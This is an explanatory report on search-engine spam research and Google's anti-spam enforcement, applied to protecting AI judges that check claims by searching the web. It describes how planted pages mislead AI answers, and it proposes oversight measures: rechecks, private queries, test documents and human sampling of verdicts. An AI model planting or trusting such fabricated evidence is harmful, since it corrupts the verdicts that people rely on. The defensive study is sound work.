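Hacked sites had a median lifetime of 47 days in the search results, and 16 percent lasted for all 192 days of the main study. The median was 17 days for sites with the lowest PageRank, a measure of reputation, and 153 days for those with the highest. Addresses ending in .edu, which mostly belong to American universities, made up 6 percent of the hacked sites but accounted for 35 percent of the total impact, a measure that gave more weight to results near the top.

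To estimate sales, Leontiadis and colleagues compared about 20 million monthly visits to hacked sites with about 640,000 visits to the sites where the pharmacies took payment. If everyone who reached a payment site bought something, about 3 percent of visits to hacked sites led to a sale. If only one in ten did, the figure was 0.3 percent. Both visit counts came from public traffic estimates and some guesswork, so the range is rough.

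Even the lower figure implies about 64,000 sales a month. An earlier study had estimated that Storm, one of the largest networks of hacked computers sending spam email, produced about 2,100 sales a month. Press coverage listed by ICIR, a Californian internet research centre whose members worked on the email study, put the success rate at one in 12.5 million messages. The monthly sales are comparable, but the success rates are not, because the email rate is per message sent and the search rate is per visit to a site. People who search for a drug are already interested in it, so search spam needs far fewer attempts to make a sale.

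### What faster clean-up achieved

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin continued collecting data until September 2013. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014) found that the median time to clean up a hacked site fell from about 30 days to about 15. Even so, the share of search results that redirected people rose from around 30 percent in late 2010 to nearly 60 percent in late 2012.

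Spammers responded by hacking more sites, raising the number of hacked sites per 100 search results from about one to nearly four. If each site lasts half as long but there are four times as many, spammers still get twice as much total time in the results. Faster removal reduces n for each page, but it reduces profits only if replacing the page is expensive.

Changes by Google had similarly short-lived effects. In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality pages, and the share of redirecting results fell by 2.3 percentage points. Between April and June, the share rose by 15.5 points. Google later stopped telling websites which search had brought each visitor. The hacked sites had used that information to decide whom to redirect. But Google had announced the change well in advance, and the share of redirecting results rose by another 9.9 points.

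The share finally began to fall in early 2013, after the main browsers had started hiding the same information. Leontiadis and colleagues don't claim that this caused the drop. Some of the spam had also moved to methods their software couldn't detect, though not enough to account for the whole drop. Because Google limited automated searches, the later data came from fewer searches, and the researchers had to resample the earlier data to make the two comparable.

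The hacked pages appeared in searches by people who wanted to buy drugs illegally, but they were also the largest group of results for harmless searches, which included "prozac side effects." An AI judge checking a medical claim would run searches like that one.

Some parts of the trade were harder to replace. Most hacked sites sent visitors through intermediaries called traffic brokers, whose sites lasted a median of 86 days. Only seven hosting networks carried more than ten brokers a day. The researchers recommended that these networks shut the brokers down together, but nobody had tried it. When one American network apparently acted alone in 2013, some of its brokers moved to a Dutch one.

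### A spam network loses its best source of income

In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), who also wrote *Cloak and Dagger*, followed a single spam operation from the inside. After about 40 attempts, they found a hacked site's owner willing to send them the spammer's software. From it they learned how the hacked sites communicated, which let them track the network for nine months.

The network averaged only 695 sites, while comparable email networks used tens or hundreds of thousands of computers. It could still fill the results for a popular search within 24 hours, and Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting it. For ten days in April 2011, the network supplied 58 percent of the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches.

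The network's operator had little need to be careful. A month after one software update, a third of the sites were still running older versions, which promoted outdated searches. The network also kept wasting links on almost all the sites that owners had cleaned. The researchers warned nearly 70 owners that their sites were hacked, and only seven removed the software.

Most of the network's visitors ended up on sites selling fake antivirus programs, which were unusually profitable. In mid-2011, the FBI led an operation against that business. From July, hardly any of the network's search results redirected anyone. The operator then tried pirated software, malicious downloads and selling clicks to advertisers, but activity never returned to its earlier level.

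This is good evidence that cutting a spammer's income can work better than removing pages. The operator still controlled hundreds of hacked sites and had mainly lost a buyer for the visitors. But active spam in the *Juice* data fell substantially during May and June, before the operation took effect, as Google flagged more pages as malicious and owners cleaned up their sites. The police action probably ended a campaign that was already in decline. The evidence also covers only one network, and other spammers may have had better alternatives.

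### Counterfeit goods, search penalties and seized domains

Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) measured how search penalties and court orders affected sellers of counterfeit luxury goods in *Search + Seizure*. For eight months, they checked the top 100 Google results for searches related to 16 brands or product types. They found 2.7 million results that led to more than 7,400 shops selling counterfeits. For the five most affected of these 16, spam peaked at 31 to 42 percent of the top 100 results.

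Researchers estimated the shops' sales by starting orders and abandoning them at the payment page. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so two test orders a week apart showed how many orders other people had started in between. The method overestimates sales, because some of those people also left without paying, but it shows when business rises or falls.

The margins were high. A fake handbag that sold for $250 could cost as little as $20 to make. One shop had left its visitor statistics public, and they implied about one sale per 151 visits. If each sale brought in $230 before other costs, a visit was worth about $1.50.

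The next table shows how quickly defenders acted. The times are ranges because the researchers couldn't see exactly when each action happened. Greer, Burns & Crain and SMGPA seized web addresses on behalf of brand owners.

| Action | Average time before it happened | Coverage | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's "hacked" label | 13 to 32 days | 2.5% of the spam results | People could still click through |
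| Seizure by Greer, Burns & Crain | 58 to 68 days | 214 shops | 130 reopened at a new address, after 7 days on average |
| Seizure by SMGPA | 48 to 56 days | 76 shops | 57 reopened, after 15 days on average |

The two firms' court cases covered almost 40,000 addresses over about two years, but the seizures the researchers observed affected only 3.9 percent of the shops in the study. A new address cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. Some sellers planned ahead, including a fake Chanel shop that had already moved to its second address when the brand's lawyers seized the first.

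As in the invented example, seizures mostly hit the shops, which were the easiest part of the business to replace. The pages that ranked in Google stayed up and sent visitors to the new shop. Many of those pages were on hacked sites belonging to innocent people, so brand owners had a reason to leave them alone: seizing them could create legal liability.

Search penalties worked better when they covered nearly all of a campaign's results. One large campaign lost most of its top-100 search results in December 2013, and Google labelled about half of the rest as hacked. Orders fell soon afterwards, and the campaign's shops stopped processing orders. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the spammer had stopped promoting them, though they thought pressure from Google had an effect.

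Partial demotion did less to reduce orders. For most of March 2014, another campaign had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. A page that has dropped off the first page of results may still mislead an AI judge, particularly if the judge reads further down the list than most people do.

### Blocking the payments

Sellers can replace web addresses cheaply, but they also need a bank that will process card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the business that is hardest to replace. Their evidence comes from email spam, not search spam. They gathered nearly a billion spam links over three months in 2010, traced the companies behind the sites, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the payments.

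Three banks handled payments for 95 percent of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam that researchers studied. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), the banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, and the cost of switching banks meant that spammers rarely did so. The Azerbaijani bank alone handled more than 60 percent of the researchers' purchases, according to ICIR's page about the project.

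The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that similar restrictions already existed for some online gambling, but also that the idea raises civil liberties concerns. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

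Search spam may also have depended on a few banks to process payments. When Wang and colleagues bought counterfeit goods from 16 shops, three banks handled all the payments, two in China and one in Korea. These purchases show that payments were concentrated, but not that blocking them would work. Wang and colleagues cite *Priceless*, a 2012 study of payments for spam-advertised goods, as a precedent for intervening at the banks, but they didn't test the idea. The fake antivirus case is better evidence for search spam because it shows what a spammer did after losing income.

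### When the prize is a verdict

A counterfeiter needs a steady flow of customers, while someone who wants an AI judge to accept a false claim may need only one verdict. That verdict could help win a contract or get a product approved, so v may be very large even though n is 1.

Removing planted text quickly is much less useful in that case. A page that disappears after a day is a poor investment for a pharmacy, but it may last long enough for a judge to read it. There may also be no suspicious payment to block, because the benefit could come through an ordinary contract that no bank would have a reason to refuse. The gain from propaganda such as the Pravda network's may not be money.

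Writing was never the main expense for much search spam, even before language models made text cheaper. The software in the *Juice* study built its pages from snippets of other people's search results, because only a search engine had to read them. Cheap, fluent text matters more when the target is an AI judge, which has to find a specific statement that supports the claim.

Placing text can also be very cheap. Lecture slides from ICIR describe a project in which researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts for around $5,000, or roughly 4 cents each. They then helped Twitter detect accounts from the same sellers. Right after the crackdown, 90 percent of the accounts they bought were suspended on arrival, but two weeks later only 50 percent were. Prices hadn't changed, so a working account would have cost about 42 cents right after the crackdown, a tenfold increase, but only 8 cents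 two weeks later.

Generative engine optimization, the practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it, could lower the costs further. Much of it is ordinary marketing, and some is open about its purpose, such as the labelled adverts that *TIME* sells for AI agents. Its customers want sales and have no interest in AI judges, but they pay people to learn what AI systems retrieve and repeat. Someone who wants to influence a verdict could buy that knowledge instead of developing it, as cloakers bought lists of search engines' addresses.

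### Costs a defender can still raise

The operator of an AI judge can make a verdict provisional and check it again before anyone benefits from it. A search company lacks this advantage because it can't undo a purchase after someone has clicked on a bad result.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier would earn $200,000 if a judge accepted a false claim. Planting text costs $5,000 and works one time in ten, so the expected gain is $20,000, which is more than the cost. Taking the page down the next day doesn't change the expected gain. If the customer has the claim rechecked before signing and catches nine out of ten false acceptances, the expected gain falls to $2,000, which is less than the $5,000 cost.

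In the field studies, Google took two to five weeks to label hacked pages, and half of the hacked pharmacy sites had disappeared from the results or stopped redirecting within 47 days. Waiting two months before a recheck would therefore give other defenders time to act. The recheck should include a new search for evidence, since planted text that nobody has noticed will still be there. Many decisions can't wait that long, so this suits large contracts and approvals better than everyday answers.

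Operators can also make placement more expensive by giving less weight to text that appeared only after the claim became worth proving. The network described in *Juice* filled a set of search results in just a day. Text that has to stay up for months costs more to maintain, and moderators and search engines have longer to find it. The operator would need to check the age of the passage rather than the site, because the pharmacy spammers put new text on old, respected sites. This rule would also count against honest claims about recent events, so a person should review those cases.

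Penalties for planting evidence may be easier to apply in AI oversight than in web search. Search spammers are often anonymous, but the operator of an AI judge usually knows whose claim it is checking and can set a penalty by contract. The operator would need proof of who placed the text, though, because a rival could plant false support for a company's claim to get the company punished.

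## How search engines enforced their rules, and what an AI judge can copy

Google also risked punishing the wrong party. When it began demoting sites for having bad links, people could harm a rival by creating bad links to the rival's site. Google later switched to ignoring most of those links. The operator of an AI judge who finds planted text can similarly either penalize the party the text favors or ignore it.

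### Penalties people could see

Google's most direct response to spam is a manual action, in which a human reviewer demotes or removes some or all of a site's pages. In February 2011, *The New York Times* showed Google evidence that someone had paid for thousands of links to the department store J. C. Penney. The store's result for "Samsonite carry on luggage" fell from first place to 71st in about two hours. Penney denied any part in buying the links and fired its search consultants.

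A penalty like this warns other companies, but it also shows spammers what Google can recognise. If a site loses its ranking just after its owner buys links from one seller, the owner knows to try another seller.

Google can't review the whole web by hand, so it also changed its ranking system. Panda, released the same month, scored whole sites for quality, so a site with many thin pages could lose rankings for its good ones too. Google estimated that the first version noticeably changed about 12 percent of US searches. Penguin, released in April 2012, demoted sites for link schemes and keyword stuffing, and affected about 3 percent of searches in English.

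iPullRank's *The Vicious Cycle of SEO* reports that Lily Ray, a search consultant, describes both updates as part of a cycle in which someone finds a tactic that works, others copy it until it is everywhere, and Google shuts it down. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Increase Enforcement On User Generated Content Spam With Penalties?* (2021) noted that manual actions had become less common over the years even as spam grew.

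### From demoting sites to ignoring links

After Penguin, bad links could hurt the site they pointed to, no matter who had created them. In October 2012, Google released a tool that let site owners list links they wanted Google to ignore. This helped, but innocent owners still had to search through links that strangers had made.

Recovery was slow too. Google recalculated Penguin only occasionally, so a site that removed its bad links could still be demoted until the next run. The last wait began in October 2014 and lasted almost two years.

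In September 2016, Google made Penguin part of its main ranking system and began updating it continuously. From then on, Penguin mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. A site therefore gained nothing from buying links that Google recognised as spam, and could do little harm by creating spam links to a rival's site.

Suppose a true claim has three genuine sources, and a rival who wants it rejected plants two crude fakes that also support it. A judge that rejects every claim with planted support would reject this one, while a judge that ignores the fakes would accept it on the three genuine sources. If the claim were false and had only the two fakes, both judges would reject it.

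Ignoring planted text also does less harm when a detector makes a mistake, because the judge loses one honest page rather than a whole site. But it is a weak deterrent, because someone whose planted text fails loses only the time and money spent placing it and can try again. An operator can therefore ignore the text when deciding the claim and handle any penalty separately, once it has proof of who was responsible.

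### The policies of 2024

Google's older rule banned "automatically generated content." Language models made that rule hard to enforce, because nobody could tell how a model's text had been produced once a person had lightly edited it. In November 2023, a marketer described using AI to write about 1,800 articles for the startup Causal, with topics taken from a spreadsheet tutorial site. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites figures showing that Causal's traffic dropped by more than two-thirds between early October and mid-December.

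In March 2024, Google introduced three spam policies. The policy on scaled content prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. Google hasn't published a threshold for how many pages break the rule. The policy on expired domains covers buying an abandoned address to exploit its reputation. Google's example is casino pages on a former elementary school's site. The third, on site reputation, covers outside material that a site publishes mainly because the site already ranks well.

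These rules depend on purpose, which a reviewer has to infer. In site reputation cases, reviewers consider whether the pages match the rest of the site in appearance and quality, who takes responsibility for them, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor decides the case. An AI judge could ask the same questions to work out whether a newspaper's staff vouch for a page on its site.

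### The BBC tests and the new wording

Early in 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about technology journalists good at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented a group of traffic police skilled with hula hoops. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described them as real.

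These tests show that a single page can be enough, but not how often it is. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists before. Germain had created a data void, so his page had almost no competition.

A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, published an article that put herself first in a later contest, but the AI system still named Germain as champion. Germain thought the main reason was that other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which described it as false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make it more prominent. An AI judge that reads only snippets could make a similar mistake, because a snippet may include the claim and cut off the denial.

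Germain also reported finding manipulated answers about health products and retirement savings. On May 15, 2026, Google changed its definition of spam, which according to Gizmodo hadn't mentioned AI before, to include attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. In *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, Ticong (2026) connects the change to the BBC's reporting, but Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. PPC Land also found no new rules in the update.

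Even a clarification was useful, because a penalty in ordinary search hadn't always carried over to AI answers. In January 2025, Search Engine Roundtable reported that sites with manual actions could still appear in AI Overviews. An operator that buys search results from another company should check whether that company's penalties apply to the results its judge receives.

### Different penalties in Europe

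Publishers objected to the site reputation policy because sponsored sections and product reviews are a normal source of income for newspapers. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. Google responded in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that people who see a payday lender's page on a respected site think they are dealing with that site. It added that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

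Google nevertheless stopped applying these manual actions to search results in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on August 30, 2026. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google hoped to settle the case, which could have led to a fine of up to 10 percent of its global annual revenue.

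In the EEA, Google may now treat the disputed section as separate from the rest of the site. Google normally presumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain, but it drops that presumption for the separate section, which over time ranks on its own merits. Outside the EEA, Google can still demote the pages.

The European approach is the better model for an AI judge. It removes the borrowed reputation, which was the actual problem, and lets a useful page compete. We don't know whether it keeps out as much spam, but researchers could find out by running the same searches inside and outside the EEA. A judge that searches from Frankfurt may get different evidence from one that searches from Virginia, so its audit records should include where each search came from.

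### Spam on other people's platforms

In October 2026, Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, AI-generated content or small web apps. It asked these services to keep pages out of search by default when users only mean to share them by link. It also suggested watching for sudden increases in new public pages, or for a few users who create a large proportion of them.

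Google offered this as advice to platforms and didn't announce any penalties. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that another consultant, Marie Haynes, asked whether manual actions would follow. The advice could still help AI judges by keeping some pages from reaching the index, because a platform can see who created a page and how many others they made, and a judge can't.

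### What enforcement achieved

Most evidence on enforcement comes from outsiders who watch search results change. One of the more careful studies, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024), tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Compared with pages on the web in general, high-ranking pages tended to be more heavily optimised, have more links that earned the publisher a commission, and show more signs of poor writing. Google's updates reduced spam, but usually only temporarily, though its results improved somewhat over the year. The study ended before the 2024 policies, so it describes the problem they were meant to solve.

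Google has since acted more often, releasing four spam updates in 2026 (in March, June, August and September) compared with one in 2025, according to Ray (2026) in *Prediction*. The August update applied worldwide and in every language (Google, *August 2026 spam update*, 2026). The number of updates doesn't measure success, because more updates could mean better enforcement or more spam.

The best-documented recent case is the self-ranking list, in which a company publishes an article ranking the best products of some kind and puts its own first. Around January 20, 2026, sites with many of these lists began losing search traffic. Ray examined more than 40 of these sites. Some had hundreds or thousands of the lists, but most also published AI-written pages in bulk, so we can't attribute their losses to the lists alone.

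In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray then looked at how AI Overviews used the lists. She took 100 searches for the best business software in various categories and collected the answers from three dates between April and June 2026. Eighty of the searches produced an AI Overview. Google cited 323 self-ranking lists in these answers, but in 224 cases (69 percent) it didn't recommend the company that had written the list. It often recommended competitors that the company had named further down. For example, Google cited two lists by the survey company Pollfish but recommended Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms and Typeform.

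Citations of self-ranking lists in AI Overviews had fallen 38 percent by October, according to the headline of *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). The article also reports that 83 percent of the AI answers citing these lists left out the company that had ranked itself. Neither figure appears in Ray's earlier study. Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial interest, since consultants in her field sell help to sites that Google has penalised.

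A fall in citations fits Ray's view that Google changed how it treats these lists, but it could also have happened because companies deleted some of them, as Shopify appears to have done, or because AI Overviews started citing other kinds of pages. The 69 percent figure is harder to interpret because it has no comparison group. Most of the companies left out were little known, and Google might not have recommended them even if they had never published a list.

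The company Scrunch did compare AI answers that cited a company's own list with answers that didn't. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that answers mentioned the company 39 percent of the time when they cited its list and 19 percent when they didn't. The share that recommended the company was 7 percent with the citation and 4 percent without it. This doesn't prove that the lists caused the difference, because a well-known company is more likely to be both cited and recommended, but it does suggest that the tactic hadn't stopped working altogether.

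Evidence from ordinary search is mixed too. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites research in which several software companies lost 29 to 49 percent of their search visibility within weeks of the January change. But *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in Indig's own study of 5.32 million search results, median traffic to companies' lists had risen 38 percent since the change. (This is unrelated to Ray's 38 percent.) Both findings could be right if Google mainly demoted the heaviest users of the tactic and a typical company had only a few lists.

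Indig also points to a 30 percent fall in ChatGPT's citations of "best of" lists between December 2025 and January 2026. Most of that period came before Google's demotions, so something else probably contributed too.

An AI judge can still learn from how Google's answers handled Pollfish. A company's praise for itself is weak evidence, but its admission that a competitor has a good product is stronger because the company gains nothing by it. A judge could ignore statements that help their author and still use the rest of the page.

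### Secrecy and appeals

After Panda, Google published 23 questions for site owners to ask about their pages, such as whether they would trust the site with a credit card number. It didn't publish the signals its software used, because it thought people would manipulate them.

The same issue came up in the US government's antitrust case against Google. In September 2025, the judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of the data behind its search index, including each page's spam score, but rejected broader demands for Google's ranking signals. When Google appealed, its head of search, Liz Reid, argued that fighting spam depends on obscurity. If the scores leaked, spammers could see which of their pages Google had missed.

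Her argument is persuasive for individual scores, because a spammer with a list of them could test thousands of pages without waiting to see how they ranked. The argument is weaker for the general rules, because Google already publishes them and outsiders can often work out a signal from search results. The government also had a reason to want the data shared, because a smaller search engine could use it to avoid spending money on junk.

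Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. Google doesn't notify sites of automated demotions. It does send written notice of manual actions, and sites can ask for reconsideration, but the notice may give little detail. Truelogic reports that one penalty covered 168,290 discussion threads on windowsforum.com, and that the site's operators said Google hadn't given a single example of a bad page. An outside consultant guessed that the cause was a chatbot that had posted more than 100,000 answers there.

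In site reputation cases, Google also promises sites in the EEA a quick answer to each request, a fuller explanation, and access to mediation if the site still disagrees. The operator of an AI judge should offer at least this much when the judge's verdicts affect contracts or approvals. The operator deals with far fewer parties than Google does, so it can explain each verdict.

The operator can publish the kinds of evidence the judge accepts, its measured error rates, and the appeals process. It can tell the party under review which pages determined the verdict and which the judge ignored. Detector settings and future test documents can stay private, as long as an independent auditor can inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. Explanations will teach some people what to avoid, but without them nobody outside could find the judge's mistakes.

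Appeals also need protection. If the party under review can submit new evidence, it can submit a page that someone planted after the first verdict. A person should hear the appeal, search independently, and check when each new page first appeared.

### Using a closed or dated collection

A public search engine has to cover new pages on every subject because people search for them. An AI judge can work from a collection that outsiders can't add to, or from a copy of the web saved before anyone had a reason to plant evidence. If a contract is announced in June, the operator could use a copy saved in May.

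A saved collection covers less and goes out of date. Checking against Wikipedia alone left many more claims unsupported in Amatya and colleagues' biography tests. An old copy can also confirm claims that are no longer true. A collection saved in January 2026 would support the claim that Alex Chriss runs PayPal, although Enrique Lores has held the job since March. Someone also has to keep the collection up to date and check what goes into it.

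The operator can reduce these drawbacks by searching the closed collection first and the open web only when the collection has no answer. The judge should record whether the evidence came from the collection or the web.

### Keeping queries private

Anyone can see which pages rank on Google, and spammers use this to check whether a change worked. Google prohibits automated searches for checking rankings, but companies collect the data anyway. Ray got her AI Overview answers, including those from past dates, through a commercial tracking service.

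An AI judge can keep its searches and the order of its results private until it reaches a verdict. Someone who plants text would then have to guess whether the judge retrieved it. Keeping searches private helps less if the judge searches for each claim word for word, because the system under review wrote the claim and can predict the search. The judge could reword the claim and run several different searches, but this would take more computation per claim.

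To keep the judge's searches completely private, the operator would have to run its own search index. A small index misses pages that Google would find, and a large one is expensive to keep fresh. If the judge uses an outside search company, that company sees the queries, and websites can see which pages the judge opens. The operator also needs permission to run automated searches on Google, since Google's ban covers other kinds of automated searching too. With either arrangement, an auditor needs the full record of searches afterwards.

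### Refusing sources the judged party can edit

The operator of a search engine doesn't know who will benefit from each answer, but the operator of an AI judge usually knows whose claim the judge is checking. The judge's operator can therefore exclude that party's website, press releases and social media accounts from the evidence. If the party is an AI agent, the operator can also use the agent's activity log to find and exclude any page the agent has written on.

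This rule is narrower than blocking all user-generated content, but it can exclude the best source available. A manufacturer's own manual may be the only detailed description of its product, and a company often announces a new chief executive first on its own website. The judge could accept these pages for routine facts and for statements that count against the company, but require another source for any claim the company would profit from.

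The rule can't identify everyone working for the party under review. A company can pay for an article on a site it doesn't own, and some agencies openly sell places in other people's "best of" lists.

### Planting test documents

Germain's articles worked as test documents because he knew they were false and could check whether their claims appeared in the answers. But he published them on the open web, so they also appeared in other people's search results. An operator can avoid this by adding a false document to the judge's search results inside its own system, as Zhang and colleagues did with their invented products.

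The test measures how often the judge accepts a false claim after reading planted text. If the judge rejects all 100 false claims in a test, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the true acceptance rate for similar claims is below about 3 percent. That estimate doesn't cover planted text unlike the text tested, and the test doesn't measure how often real planted text would reach the judge. The operator should include an equal number of true claims, since a judge that rejected everything would otherwise pass.

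Test documents take work to write, because each one must be believable and someone must confirm that its claim is false. The operator also needs to replace the documents regularly, keep them out of training data, and remove the test verdicts before anyone acts on them.

### Sending samples to people

Google contracts about 12,000 people to rate search results, according to Zyppy's *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google*. Google uses their ratings to evaluate its ranking systems, and the ratings don't directly change any page's position. People can evaluate an AI judge the same way, by checking a sample of its verdicts.

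The number they need to check depends on how rare the problem is. If planted text has corrupted a share p of the verdicts, a random sample of n will include at least one corrupted verdict with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many verdicts people would have to check for a 95 percent chance of finding a corrupted one. It assumes that each check takes 20 minutes and that the reviewer always recognises a corrupted verdict.

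| Share of verdicts corrupted | Verdicts to check | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 hours |

Random samples therefore find common problems easily, but finding rare ones takes far more checks. Focusing the checks on one subject can help a lot. Suppose one verdict in a thousand is corrupted, all on a subject that makes up 2 percent of the judge's work. Five percent of the verdicts on that subject are then corrupted, so 59 checks there would be about as likely to find one as nearly 3,000 spread across everything. The operator might choose the wrong subject, so it should keep some of the reviewers' time for verdicts picked at random.
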